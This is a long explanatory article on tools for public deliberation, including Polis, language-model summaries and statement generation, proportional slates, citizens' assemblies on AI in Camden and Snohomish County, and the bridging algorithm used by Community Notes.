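Despite the split, both groups supported mandatory liability insurance for drivers and using Uber's arrival to improve taxi services. Agreement depended heavily on how a statement was worded. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups also agreed that regulation should be fair, though they disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated.

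These points of agreement are not equally useful. Two people who both want fair regulation can have opposite rules in mind, whereas a legislature can write an insurance requirement into law. The formula can't separate vague agreement from specific agreement because it uses only the votes. Polis didn't process the text of the statements, which is why it worked in Chinese without changes.

### What language models add

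Polis can collect votes from thousands of people, but turning the results into a report that a mayor could use takes dozens of hours of expert work. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, the makers of Polis and staff at Anthropic (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude could help. They used data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents had discussed how to make the area a better place to live.

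Claude first summarized the statements in batches because it could not read them all at once. One summary read "Group 0 mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which leaves unclear what the group thought about the crisis. A later version of Claude could read the whole conversation at once, and its summaries were more detailed and clearer about each group's position.

The researchers judged the summaries themselves by comparing them with a manual analysis, and gave no accuracy score. They wrote that the early summaries matched that analysis. But one of these said the second group disagreed more on infrastructure, while the later summaries presented it as common ground. Both descriptions could be true if both groups were mostly in favour and one was keener, but a mayor might draw different conclusions from them. The test shows that the summaries were plausible but doesn't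 establish that they were accurate.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the main risk is still that a fluent summary can leave out a minority's view or state it in the majority's terms, and readers who haven't seen the votes won't notice. Small and colleagues proposed showing each opinion group its own summary and asking members to rate it. They suggested having a model score how well a summary covers each statement, so that a human reviewer can check the worst-covered ones first.

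Another use is predicting missing votes, since more than 90% of the vote matrix can be empty in large conversations. The team gave a language model some of a participant's votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. Its predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it predicted a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. In most cases it was at least 90% confident.

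Predictions can be well calibrated across a whole conversation and still be wrong about particular people. People with an unusual combination of views are the hardest to predict from general patterns, and their votes may also be the ones that would reveal unexpected common ground. The team strongly opposed replacing participants with simulations, which they said would be "catastrophic" for deliberation at scale.

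*Habermolt* later provided some evidence for this concern. Its AI agents wrote some opinions from a stored profile of the user and others after interviewing the user about the topic. The opinions written from profiles were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after interviews, on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from profiles began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

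Language models can also write new statements for people to vote on. When the team asked Claude for statements likely to win broad agreement in Bowling Green, it suggested, among others, that "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". No residents voted on Claude's statements. In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Janet Connor (2026) compared them with the ten human statements that had the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. In those, residents had asked for cheaper internet, better traffic flow on Scottsville Road, and a rule that officials should abstain from votes on projects they have connections to. The statement about abstaining won 509 agree votes to 23 disagree votes.

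Connor points out that residents mostly demanded things of local government, while Claude's statements mostly asked the community to do better. Claude's statements also left out conflicts with developers and cable companies. This was partly because Claude wrote them from its own summary, which had already dropped street names and complaints about particular services. A newer model working from the original statements might do much better. The residents' own favourite statements were specific, which shows that a statement doesn't have to be vague to win broad agreement.

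The team also had Claude vote on the residents' statements. Its votes were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive group. A model with this leaning might describe one group's views more sympathetically than the other's, or write "common ground" in language that one side finds more natural. Researchers can measure this leaning in Polis by comparing the model's votes with each group's.

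Disclosure is harder because participants who know which statements a machine wrote may vote on the author instead of the content, but hiding the authorship would be deceptive. The team suggested that organisers could either announce that a conversation includes machine-written statements but not say which ones until it ends, or identify each one as machine-written immediately after a participant votes on it.

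### Choosing a proportional set of statements

A list of the most popular statements can misrepresent a divided public. Suppose 60 of 100 people support one policy and 40 support its opposite. If the 60 like five versions of their policy, those five will be the most popular statements, and a report limited to five will omit the view of the other 40. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that would give three statements to the first camp and two to the second. The method uses a language model to write the statements, so it isn't limited to what participants submitted.

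The researchers call the resulting set of statements a slate, and it must meet a standard called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the method matches each statement to n/k people, so with 100 people and five statements, each statement gets 20 people. In this example, the slate fails the standard if at least 20 people would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher but all rate their assigned statements below that level. The other statement can be anything a person could write about the topic.

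To build a slate for 100 people, the method repeats the following steps five times:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Remove those 20 people.

This can be proved by contradiction. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement 5 or higher, but each ended up with a statement they rate below 5. When the method began the round in which it removed the first of them, all 20 were still present, so at least 20 of the remaining people would have rated that statement 5 or higher. The method must therefore have chosen a statement that did at least as well, and everyone it removed in that round rated their statement 5 or higher. That includes the first of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

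The guarantee holds only if the language model can always find the best statement and predict everyone's rating correctly. In tests on an abortion survey, OpenAI's GPT-4o mispredicted ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two actual ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 87% of the time. The model was good at writing a statement for a given group but poor at working out which people could agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find those groups.

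A language model can read only so much text at once, which is a problem for large groups. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model can consider only an eighth of the participants at a time, some patterns of opinion require exponentially many requests. These patterns are contrived, however. If opinions have a simpler structure, such as positions along a few dimensions, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't need to grow with the number of participants.

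The researchers tried the method in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population by gender and past voting, to describe their views on abortion in detail. The system produced five statements from their answers. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. For comparison, the team gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it to write five representative statements directly.

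A new sample of 100 people then rated all ten statements. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that produced the highest average rating.

| | Full method | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

This is a better test than the Bowling Green summaries had, because the people being represented rated the slates. The high scores partly reflect the assignment, which the researchers chose after seeing the ratings. That raises both slates' scores, so it doesn't explain the six-point gap between them. But the gap is small, and if the two results came from separate samples, its 95% interval would run from about −5 to +17 points. The same people rated both slates, so the true interval may be narrower, but one trial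 of this size can't establish that the full method is better than a simple prompt.

The researchers also could not confirm that the slate met their standard, because nobody can test it against every possible statement. They checked it against the five statements from the direct prompt. The largest coalition with a complaint would have had five people, well short of the 20 required for a violation. In the reverse comparison, the largest coalition had nine. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend letting participants vote on each other's statements alongside the slate, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

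Unlike the Habermas Machine's group statement, a proportional slate can succeed even if people agree on nothing, because each part of the public only has to recognise its own view in it. The researchers avoided rewarding average agreement across the whole slate because they expected that to produce vague, inoffensive statements.

### Finding agreement and producing it

Polis finds agreement by offering people many statements until some win support on both sides, so nobody has to change their mind. If each statement has a 2% chance of winning 80% support in every group, a conversation with 10 statements has an 18% chance of including at least one that does, and a conversation with 100 has an 87% chance. The second conversation will seem more successful even if its participants are just as divided.

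A standard Polis conversation also can't show whether views changed, because it doesn't survey participants before and after. The Uber consultation showed that both groups wanted liability insurance, but not whether either group had wanted it less at the start. The Polis score measures approval of whatever statements participants wrote, unlike the position ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments.

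Participants may still change their minds as they read what others have written. The developers hoped that showing people their common ground would help break political deadlocks. But Small and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no study had examined how different ways of displaying results affect people's behaviour in a conversation. Revel and Pénigaud note that most tools of this kind ask participants to reflect on their positions only minimally or not at all. Researchers could show the map to a random subset of participants, then ask everyone to vote again on the statements they saw first.

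Small and colleagues suggest that machine-written statements might help Polis conversations "converge" faster, meaning that the software would become better at predicting votes. This doesn't require participants to agree, since votes are also easy to predict when two camps disagree about everything.

Finding existing agreement is useful in itself. Taxi and Uber drivers who learn that both sides accept compulsory insurance can settle that point and spend their time on the points they still dispute. Revel and Pénigaud argue that such tools should help a public discover what it thinks rather than make binding decisions. Polis suits that role because a high score identifies a promising proposal but doesn't show whether people would still support it after hearing its drawbacks.

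### Whether popular statements add up to a consensus

Rogier de la Rive Box, who led a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, raised a more basic objection. His association had tried Polis once and decided not to continue. Connor learned about Polis while researching participatory democracy in the Netherlands, and contacted him. He told her by email that the statements in the trial had "no substantive connections" to one another, yet the software had identified consensus among them. In his view, consensus requires people to talk in person.

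His objection rests on simple logic. Suppose a different fifth of the participants opposes each of five statements, and everyone else supports it. Each statement has 80% support, but nobody supports all five. The statements may also be incompatible in practice, as when large majorities want both lower local taxes and more spending on roads. Polis scores each statement separately, so participants don't have to choose between them or accept one in exchange for another.

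Connor argues that the developers have changed what consensus means. In the tradition of Habermas, people create consensus by exchanging reasons, whereas the developers, in their talks and papers, describe it as a pattern already present in people's opinions that an algorithm can reveal. She thinks language models could take this further by producing "illusions of consensus", in which people accept statements too generic for a government to act on.

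Her evidence is stronger for the claim about how developers talk than for any claim about how Polis works in practice. She analysed interviews, lectures, papers and media coverage, but did not observe Polis consultations. The Dutch evidence is one organiser's account of one trial, and concerns about data protection also contributed to his decision. She found no one else who had made the same criticism publicly. The trial may also have been too small, since Polis needs at least dozens of participants and tens of statements to work well.

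Still, the objection applies to large consultations too, because more votes don't create connections between statements. De la Rive Box's preferred remedy was to discuss the Polis statements in person, much as vTaiwan held face-to-face talks after its online stage. Such talks let people weigh the popular statements against each other, but they bring back the limits on group size that Polis was meant to overcome.

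## Language models in citizens' assemblies and public deliberation about AI

Public authorities have so far used language models mainly for supporting tasks such as sorting comments, translating and answering questions. Google DeepMind's virtual assembly used a model to draft the group's text, but no public body had asked for the result. When councils and governments commissioned a process, people usually still ran the discussion and wrote the recommendations. Few organisers of these processes checked whether opinions had moved closer together.

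The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reviewed 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) announced the findings in August and listed nine kinds of use. The most widespread are summarizing contributions, answering citizens' questions with a chatbot, and machine translation. The announcement does not give the number of cases that measured changes in opinion, and the examples it includes report other results. In Cambridge, in the UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse consultation responses, and in Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation on Polis.

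Models can also make official documents easier to read. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes iDem, an EU-funded project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Its researchers found that 92% to 96% of the sentences they assessed in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. One model marks the difficult parts of a sentence and a larger one rewrites it. In one example, the models reworded a male life expectancy at birth in Scotland of 76.8 years as baby boys born there being expected to live 77 years. The rounding is harmless here, but in a briefing on taxes or benefits, a similar simplification could remove a detail that people disagree about.

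### The Waves trial in Camden

Waves is a €1 million trial led by Demos, a British think tank, to find out whether software can help councils involve many more people in deliberation. The London borough of Camden tried it first, on adult social care, from September 2025 to March 2026. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four stages that alternated between an open online question and a small paid panel.

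| Stage | Participants | Software | How it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,200 residents | Remesh, a survey platform | The council kept the written answers but not the platform's consensus analysis |
| 2 | Panel of 41 | PSi, for audio discussion and voting, and KnowMore, which answers questions from vetted sources | The council found PSi unsuitable, and few people used KnowMore |
| 3 | Over 550 residents | Remesh | Residents commented on the findings so far |
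| 4 | 30 of the 41 | Zoom | The panel discussed, wrote and voted |

The Sortition Foundation drew 50 panel members by lot from nearly 800 people who had answered the first question and said they were interested in doing more. The lottery therefore excluded residents who had ignored the project. Of the 50, 41 took part.

In the first stage, residents wrote what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. They then saw a random selection of other people's answers and said whether they agreed. Remesh used these votes to predict how residents would have voted on answers they had not seen, and looked for areas of consensus in the predictions. Camden did not use this analysis because the supplier hadn't resolved Camden's technical questions. *Digital Democracy*, a page by Waves co-director Miller, describes the process as ranking statements by their appeal across polarized audiences.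 The Remesh analysis was the closest thing to this in Camden, and since it wasn't used, the trial provides little evidence on whether software can find common ground among 1,200 people.

PSi was supposed to let small groups run themselves. The panel had proposed 71 possible actions, too many for everyone to discuss. PSi placed people in audio rooms for ten minutes, had them vote on a few ideas and removed the least popular. It repeated this until four ideas were left in the fourth and final round. PSi could therefore remove an idea before many members had discussed it, and the council concluded that the ranking lacked rigour. The council had more confidence in an earlier PSi vote on ten broad priorities, because a larger share of the panel had discussed each one. Staff also had to check PSi's AI analysis by hand.

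The software nudged people who had not spoken. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a member of the Waves team recalls that some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants, depending on the session, felt they had been able to share their views. Several participants thought the 10 to 15 minute discussions were too long, while the council worried that ten minutes was too short to consider the trade-offs. Both complaints may be fair, since a group without a facilitator can run out of things to say before it has weighed its options.

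The council used only Zoom for the last stage. Over 12 hours, the panel wrote down what it expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Members had set the consensus threshold at 73%, and support in the five areas ranged from 83% to 97%. If all 30 members voted each time, between one and five withheld their support.

The panel agreed strongly, but this is not evidence that AI produced the agreement. The panel reached it with human facilitators, after the council had dropped the tools it found inadequate. Eleven of the 41 original members had left, and the topic may not have divided people much from the start. One expectation was for "fair and sustainable funding", which people can support without agreeing on who should pay. The council reports that 83% of the panel felt their perspective had changed a lot, but it gives no ratings of members' positions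 before and after, so the direction of the change is unknown.

Waves was meant to make deliberation cheaper, and its self-running groups were supposed to reduce staff time. Camden's delivery budget was £31,500, which is small for a project of this size, but it excluded evaluation and the time of council and Demos staff. A second trial, in South Staffordshire, gives Demos a chance to record staff hours and test the consensus analysis that Camden set aside.

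### A randomized experiment in Finland

Camden had no comparison group, so it couldn't have measured the effect of its tools even if they had all worked. An experiment held in Finland in spring 2026 did have one. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes how about 400 university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied whether participants used AI to learn about the issue and whether AI helped to integrate their different viewpoints, which gave four conditions: neither use, either one alone, or both.

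Surveys before and after the deliberation cover knowledge, attitudes and trust. Participants also rate the quality of the discussion and its outcome. The abstract describes this plan but gives no results.

The design can separate the effect of an AI tutor from that of an AI summarizer, which Camden's succession of tools could not, but the sample size limits which effects it can detect. If the students were split evenly and each counted as an independent observation, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.28 for either use of AI. Li and colleagues found effects of about that size when a chatbot prepared people for a discussion. Testing whether the two uses reinforce each other requires comparing four groups of about 100, which doubles the smallest reliably detectable effect to 0.56. Both thresholds would be higher if students who deliberated together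 influenced each other.

The topic also makes the results harder to interpret. A student who gets a wrong answer from an AI tutor while discussing AI in universities has learned something about the issue itself. Any difference in attitudes between conditions could come from this experience rather than from better or worse deliberation. Repeating the experiment on an unrelated topic, such as housing, would help distinguish these explanations.

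### Reluctance to take part

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany how willing they would be to join a deliberation and how good they expected it to be. Some read about a process that used AI for tasks such as facilitation, and others read about one run by people. On average, those who read about the AI version were less willing to join and expected lower quality, a difference the researchers call the AI penalty.

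The penalty appeared among people who already saw serious risks or few benefits in AI. Those who saw large benefits were more willing to join the AI version than the human one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide", in which attitudes to AI, along with older influences such as education, affect who takes part.

As Sharoff points out, the survey did not show people any actual AI output. Respondents judged a description, and some might change their minds after using a good system. Studies of people who have used such a system, on the other hand, may miss those who were put off by the idea and never signed up. So the high ratings in these studies and the reluctance in the German survey could both be accurate.

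Even a modest drop in willingness to join an AI-run assembly could noticeably change who takes part. Suppose half of a city's residents are wary of AI, and 4% of residents, wary or not, would accept an invitation to an assembly run by people. If AI runs it and acceptance among the wary falls to 3%, they will make up 43% of the volunteers instead of half. Selecting members by age, sex and district won't correct this, because wary and enthusiastic people can share all three. The distortion matters most when the assembly is also about AI. Organisers could reduce it by asking volunteers about their attitudes to AI and then selecting members to match a survey of the whole population.

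Before launching Waves, Camden Council held two workshops where residents saw some of the tools and discussed conditions for using them. Participants worried about accuracy, legitimacy and environmental impact but supported a trial. They had chosen to attend an event about AI, though, so they may have been more open to it than other residents.

### Public input on how chatbots should behave

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The project was called Collective Constitutional AI, after Anthropic's practice of training its models on a written list of principles, or constitution. Participants proposed rules and voted on them in Polis. The researchers turned the widely supported rules into a constitution, trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

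Polis identified two opinion groups that agreed on most statements but disagreed on some questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should put the needs of marginalised communities first. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

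The consensus requirement kept contested principles out of the constitution, but a chatbot still has to respond when users raise those subjects. Its responses depend on its other principles and on its earlier training, which the participants had no say in. Participants therefore had the most influence on subjects where they were least divided. Like other Polis conversations, the exercise could not show whether anyone's views had changed.

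In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this project, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models. The company itself decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

Meta used deliberative polls instead. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Meta's second Community Forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how chatbots should interact with users. They discussed 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Stanford's online platform ran the discussions, encouraged quiet members to speak and helped groups write questions for a panel of experts.

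Majorities in all four countries found it acceptable for chatbots to behave in a humanlike way or draw on a user's earlier conversations, provided that users knew about it. This gives companies fairly clear guidance on disclosure, but less on the harder commercial question of how humanlike a chatbot should be once users have been told.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that the programme has grown into a cross-industry effort to consult people on the design of AI. Rose worked at Meta while it was developing the forums and favours more of them, so he is well informed but not impartial. The growth shows that other companies see some value in the method. Determining whether it affected their products would require knowing their earlier plans and which ones they changed.

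### Taiwan's deliberation on information integrity

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online deliberation with about 450 people on how to use AI to protect the integrity of information. The ministry texted invitations to randomly chosen phone numbers, and participants met in small video groups. Audrey Tang, then the minister, has described broad agreement that large online platforms should take more responsibility for what they carry, including by identifying their advertisers. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

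The order of events is weak evidence that the deliberation led to the legislation, because fraudulent advertisements with faked celebrity endorsements were already a political problem in Taiwan and the government had its own reasons to act. Comparing the ministry's drafts from before and after the event would give better evidence. If the deliberation did lead to the legislation, it would be one of the clearest cases of public input doing so.

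Tang also advocates this kind of process. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose repeats Tang's claim that Taiwan's innovations in governance raised public trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Over those years Taiwan also elected a new governing party and won praise for its early handling of the Covid-19 pandemic, either of which could account for much of the rise. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Tang published on 7 October, makes a more modest case for looking beyond opinion polls. Frazier writes that polls show a surge in demand for AI regulation but are only a broad guide to which regulation people would support.

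Taiwanese organisations have also tried using AI to facilitate discussions. UDN's *韓國瑜：嘗試在民主治理中導入AI 開啟更多可能性* describes a forum held by the Taiwan Foundation for Democracy at which AI agents led a citizens' group discussing phones in schools. One agent's voice was based on Tang's. The event showed that an agent could chair such a discussion in public, but it was not designed to compare AI and human chairs.

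### The Snohomish County assembly

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on how its government should use AI. The county council had voted 3–1 to hold the assembly the previous July, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Nate Nehring, a Republican councilmember and one of the sponsors, thought AI might be less polarizing than other subjects because people would arrive with fewer partisan positions.

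The fullest account is *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) by KNKX, a public radio station whose reporting on officials' use of ChatGPT helped prompt the assembly. It describes 29 residents, selected to reflect the county's population, who met over three weekends and received $500 each. They heard from experts, acted out scenes such as a 911 call answered by an AI system that was slow to understand the caller, and wrote proposals. The members discussed AI but did not use it to deliberate. Human facilitators ran the sessions, and members commented on each other's ideas with sticky notes.

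Some members arrived wanting the county to use no AI, while others feared the county would fall behind without it. They soon agreed that they disliked automated phone calls, but they found other questions harder. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while some members wanted a limit closer to 5%. Members also debated whether staff should disclose when they used AI to answer emails or be barred from doing so. The assembly eventually recommended disclosure.

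Each recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. They included human control of final decisions, legal recourse for residents whose data leaks, and an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county staff. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or classes of job received 79%. With 29 voters, 23 votes is 79% and 24 is 83%, so the proposal probably failed by one vote.

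That calculation depends on the size of the assembly, which sources report differently. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40 members, the number the organisers originally planned. KNKX and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* both give 29, and the latter reports that members worked for around 40 hours each. That makes about 1,160 hours, which is consistent with New America's total of more than 1,000.

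The 35 recommendations show what the members could agree on by the end, but not how far their views had moved. Each recommendation needed 80% support to pass, so all of them were popular, however divided the group remained on other proposals. Several dozen others won between 50% and 80% and went into the report as having "broad support". KNKX found that some members had changed their minds. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see how AI could help with translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, said he had begun to think more about its social effects. These accounts suggest convergence, but the organisers would have needed to survey all 29 members before and after to measure it.

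The facilitators also influenced what the group could agree or disagree about. Jessica Rhodes, who opposed AI partly because of its environmental effects, said the facilitators kept steering members away from data centres. The organisers replied that they had to focus on matters the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators accepted them as an appendix. This was a reasonable compromise, but it kept one of the sharpest disagreements out of the main discussions.

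The assembly heard from no county staff, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring would have preferred to send people from the IT department. Their absence made it harder for officials to steer the result, but members also could not ask the people who run the systems which proposals would work.

An evaluation may answer some of these questions. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, FIDE North America, which promotes deliberative democracy, was to advise on the design and then evaluate the process. Doing both would give it useful inside knowledge, but it would partly be assessing its own advice.

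### Other assemblies and forums on AI

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI Act, a state law on algorithms that make or inform decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups. The control groups make this a stronger design than Snohomish's for measuring change. But the Colorado sample is so small that, even if it were perfectly random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

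The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* describes a two-stage process on AI and work in 2026. Anyone in California could describe their experience and suggest action, and a smaller group selected to reflect the workforce would then discuss the ideas live. The stated goal is to find areas of agreement. In Utah, a coalition of non-profits has run pilot forums on AI policy. The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* describes them as an attempt to connect elected officials with what citizens think.

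Brussels has planned a citizens' assembly for autumn 2026. About 65 residents will consider how the region can make its use of digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible, and will send recommendations to the regional government, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026). The assembly is part of a series on climate, so it starts from the environmental questions that Snohomish's facilitators tried to limit.

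Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to build community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and governments would accept a slower pace if they could trust their rivals to do the same, which requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Unlike a county assembly, which can address a council that has agreed to listen, a global assembly would have to win the attention of companies and states whose disputes are of a different kind.

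### What officials did with the recommendations

Most sponsors promise only to consider an assembly's recommendations. In Snohomish, members presented their report to the county council in July 2026, and the council formally recognized their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Councilmembers had said they would consider turning recommendations into law. As of early October, they do not seem to have enacted any of the 35, though three months is a short time for legislation.

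Camden Council planned to take its findings to its cabinet, the councillors who lead it, in the same month. It committed to checking residents' ideas for duplication, feasibility and legal problems, and to aligning them with its existing strategies. This alignment could help the ideas become policy, or it could favour those that match what the council already intended.

Researchers cannot measure an assembly's influence just by counting the recommendations that were adopted. Many governments already require staff to disclose their use of AI and to keep a human responsible for final decisions, so Snohomish might have adopted both rules without an assembly. A council can also have good reasons to reject a popular proposal. A better test would start before the assembly meets, with officials recording their plans and the options they have ruled out. Researchers could then look for decisions that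 changed and ask officials why they rejected certain recommendations.

Even a willing sponsor may not control the outcome. Stanford's participants discussed provisions of Colorado's AI law in October 2025, but Rose notes that the state repealed and replaced the law within months. The participants' views on particular safeguards could still inform other states.

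## Community Notes and bridging-based ranking

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is far larger than any citizens' assembly. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. X publishes the algorithm and its data, which allowed Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) to analyse about 213 million ratings by more than a million people in *Two Fault Lines*.

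Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it showed a note if at least 84% of the ratings were favourable, a threshold that a large group with shared politics could meet on its own. At the end of February 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which identifies content that people like regardless of their position. Recommendation systems use similar mathematics to show people content that suits their own position. Ovadya and Thorburn later generalised the bridging approach as bridging-based ranking, which others have proposed for news feeds and for governance.

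### How the algorithm scores a note

In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, describe the algorithm. It starts by predicting how each person would rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The term μ reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater intercept iᵤ reflects how generous one person is. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ are positions on a single line. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software infers these positions from which people rate the same notes alike, without labels for who is liberal or conservative.

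A note's score is its intercept iₙ, the approval that remains after the model accounts for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and labelled it unhelpful if the intercept was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

In the invented example below, μ is 0.2 and all ten raters are equally generous, with intercepts of 0. Nine are at +1 on the line and one is at −1.

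| | Note intercept | Note factor | Prediction for the nine | Prediction for the one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.10 | −0.50 | 0.94 |

Predictions can fall below 0 or above 1 because the formula adds its terms. Note B has the higher average, but only note A reaches 0.40, so only note A appears. Under the old rule, note B would have appeared if the nine raters had rated it helpful and the other one had not, since 90% of its ratings would have been favourable.

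To choose the intercepts and factors, the software makes this total as small as possible:

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts, including μ) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures prediction error. The other two penalise large values, and the penalty on intercepts is five times that on factors. When a factor and an intercept could explain a note's popularity equally well, the model therefore attributes most of it to the factor. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties this way because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

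The next table shows the effect on a note with ten ratings. It keeps μ at 0.2 and the raters' positions at +1 or −1, and gives the note intercept and factor that minimise the total.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at +1, all "helpful" | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |
| Nine at +1 "helpful", one at −1 "not helpful" | 0.29 | 0.51 | No |
| Nine at +1 "helpful", one at −1 "helpful" | 0.77 | 0.03 | Yes |
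| Five at +1 and five at −1, all "helpful" | 0.79 | 0 | Yes |

Ten favourable ratings from one side are not enough to give a note a high intercept, because the model can fit them by adjusting the note's factor, which it penalises less. When people on both sides approve, any factor value that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other, so the model has to raise the intercept instead.

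The second and third rows differ only in one person's vote, which decides whether the note appears. This protects a small camp from a large one, but gives a lot of influence to the few people who rate notes from the other side. Real scoring is more complicated because the software estimates the raters' positions from the same data and X has added further conditions, one of which bars notes whose factor is 0.5 or more in either direction.

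Polis sorts participants into groups before calculating its group-informed consensus score. Community Notes doesn't need groups, so it treats moderates as moderates instead of placing them in the nearest group.

### Filtering the raters

The 2022 algorithm ran twice. The first run excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had rated fewer than ten notes, then gave each remaining note a provisional label. The algorithm next dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had scored poorly, and calculated the final scores from everyone else's ratings. The filters removed about half of the raters.

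The checks on how often raters agree with the eventual consensus are meant to keep out careless or malicious raters. They count only ratings made before a note had a public label, so people can't pass by copying the result. But someone who often disagrees with the consensus for good reasons also loses influence. Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, argue that consensus-based moderation pressures minority raters to go along with the majority. They propose weighting raters by how reliable their ratings have been instead of by how often they agree with others.

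### Whether the selected notes inform readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Some respondents saw only a potentially misleading post, while others also saw a note. The researchers then asked whether respondents agreed with the post's main claim.

In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the new algorithm made respondents 41% less likely to agree with the claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Respondents also found the new algorithm's notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

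The 41% figure is probably too high, because the team used the same survey to choose between algorithms, and the best performer's lead is usually partly luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%. That is a fairer estimate of the notes' effect, but the new survey included no notes chosen by the old rule, so it can't show how much of the effect came from bridging.

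Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The new algorithm narrowed this difference but did not remove it.

The measured effect also depended on the question asked. Notes reduced agreement with the post's main claim but had no significant effect on how accurate respondents thought the post was. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a factual correction but still feel the post expresses a larger truth. If so, a note can resolve a factual disagreement without reducing the political disagreement behind it.

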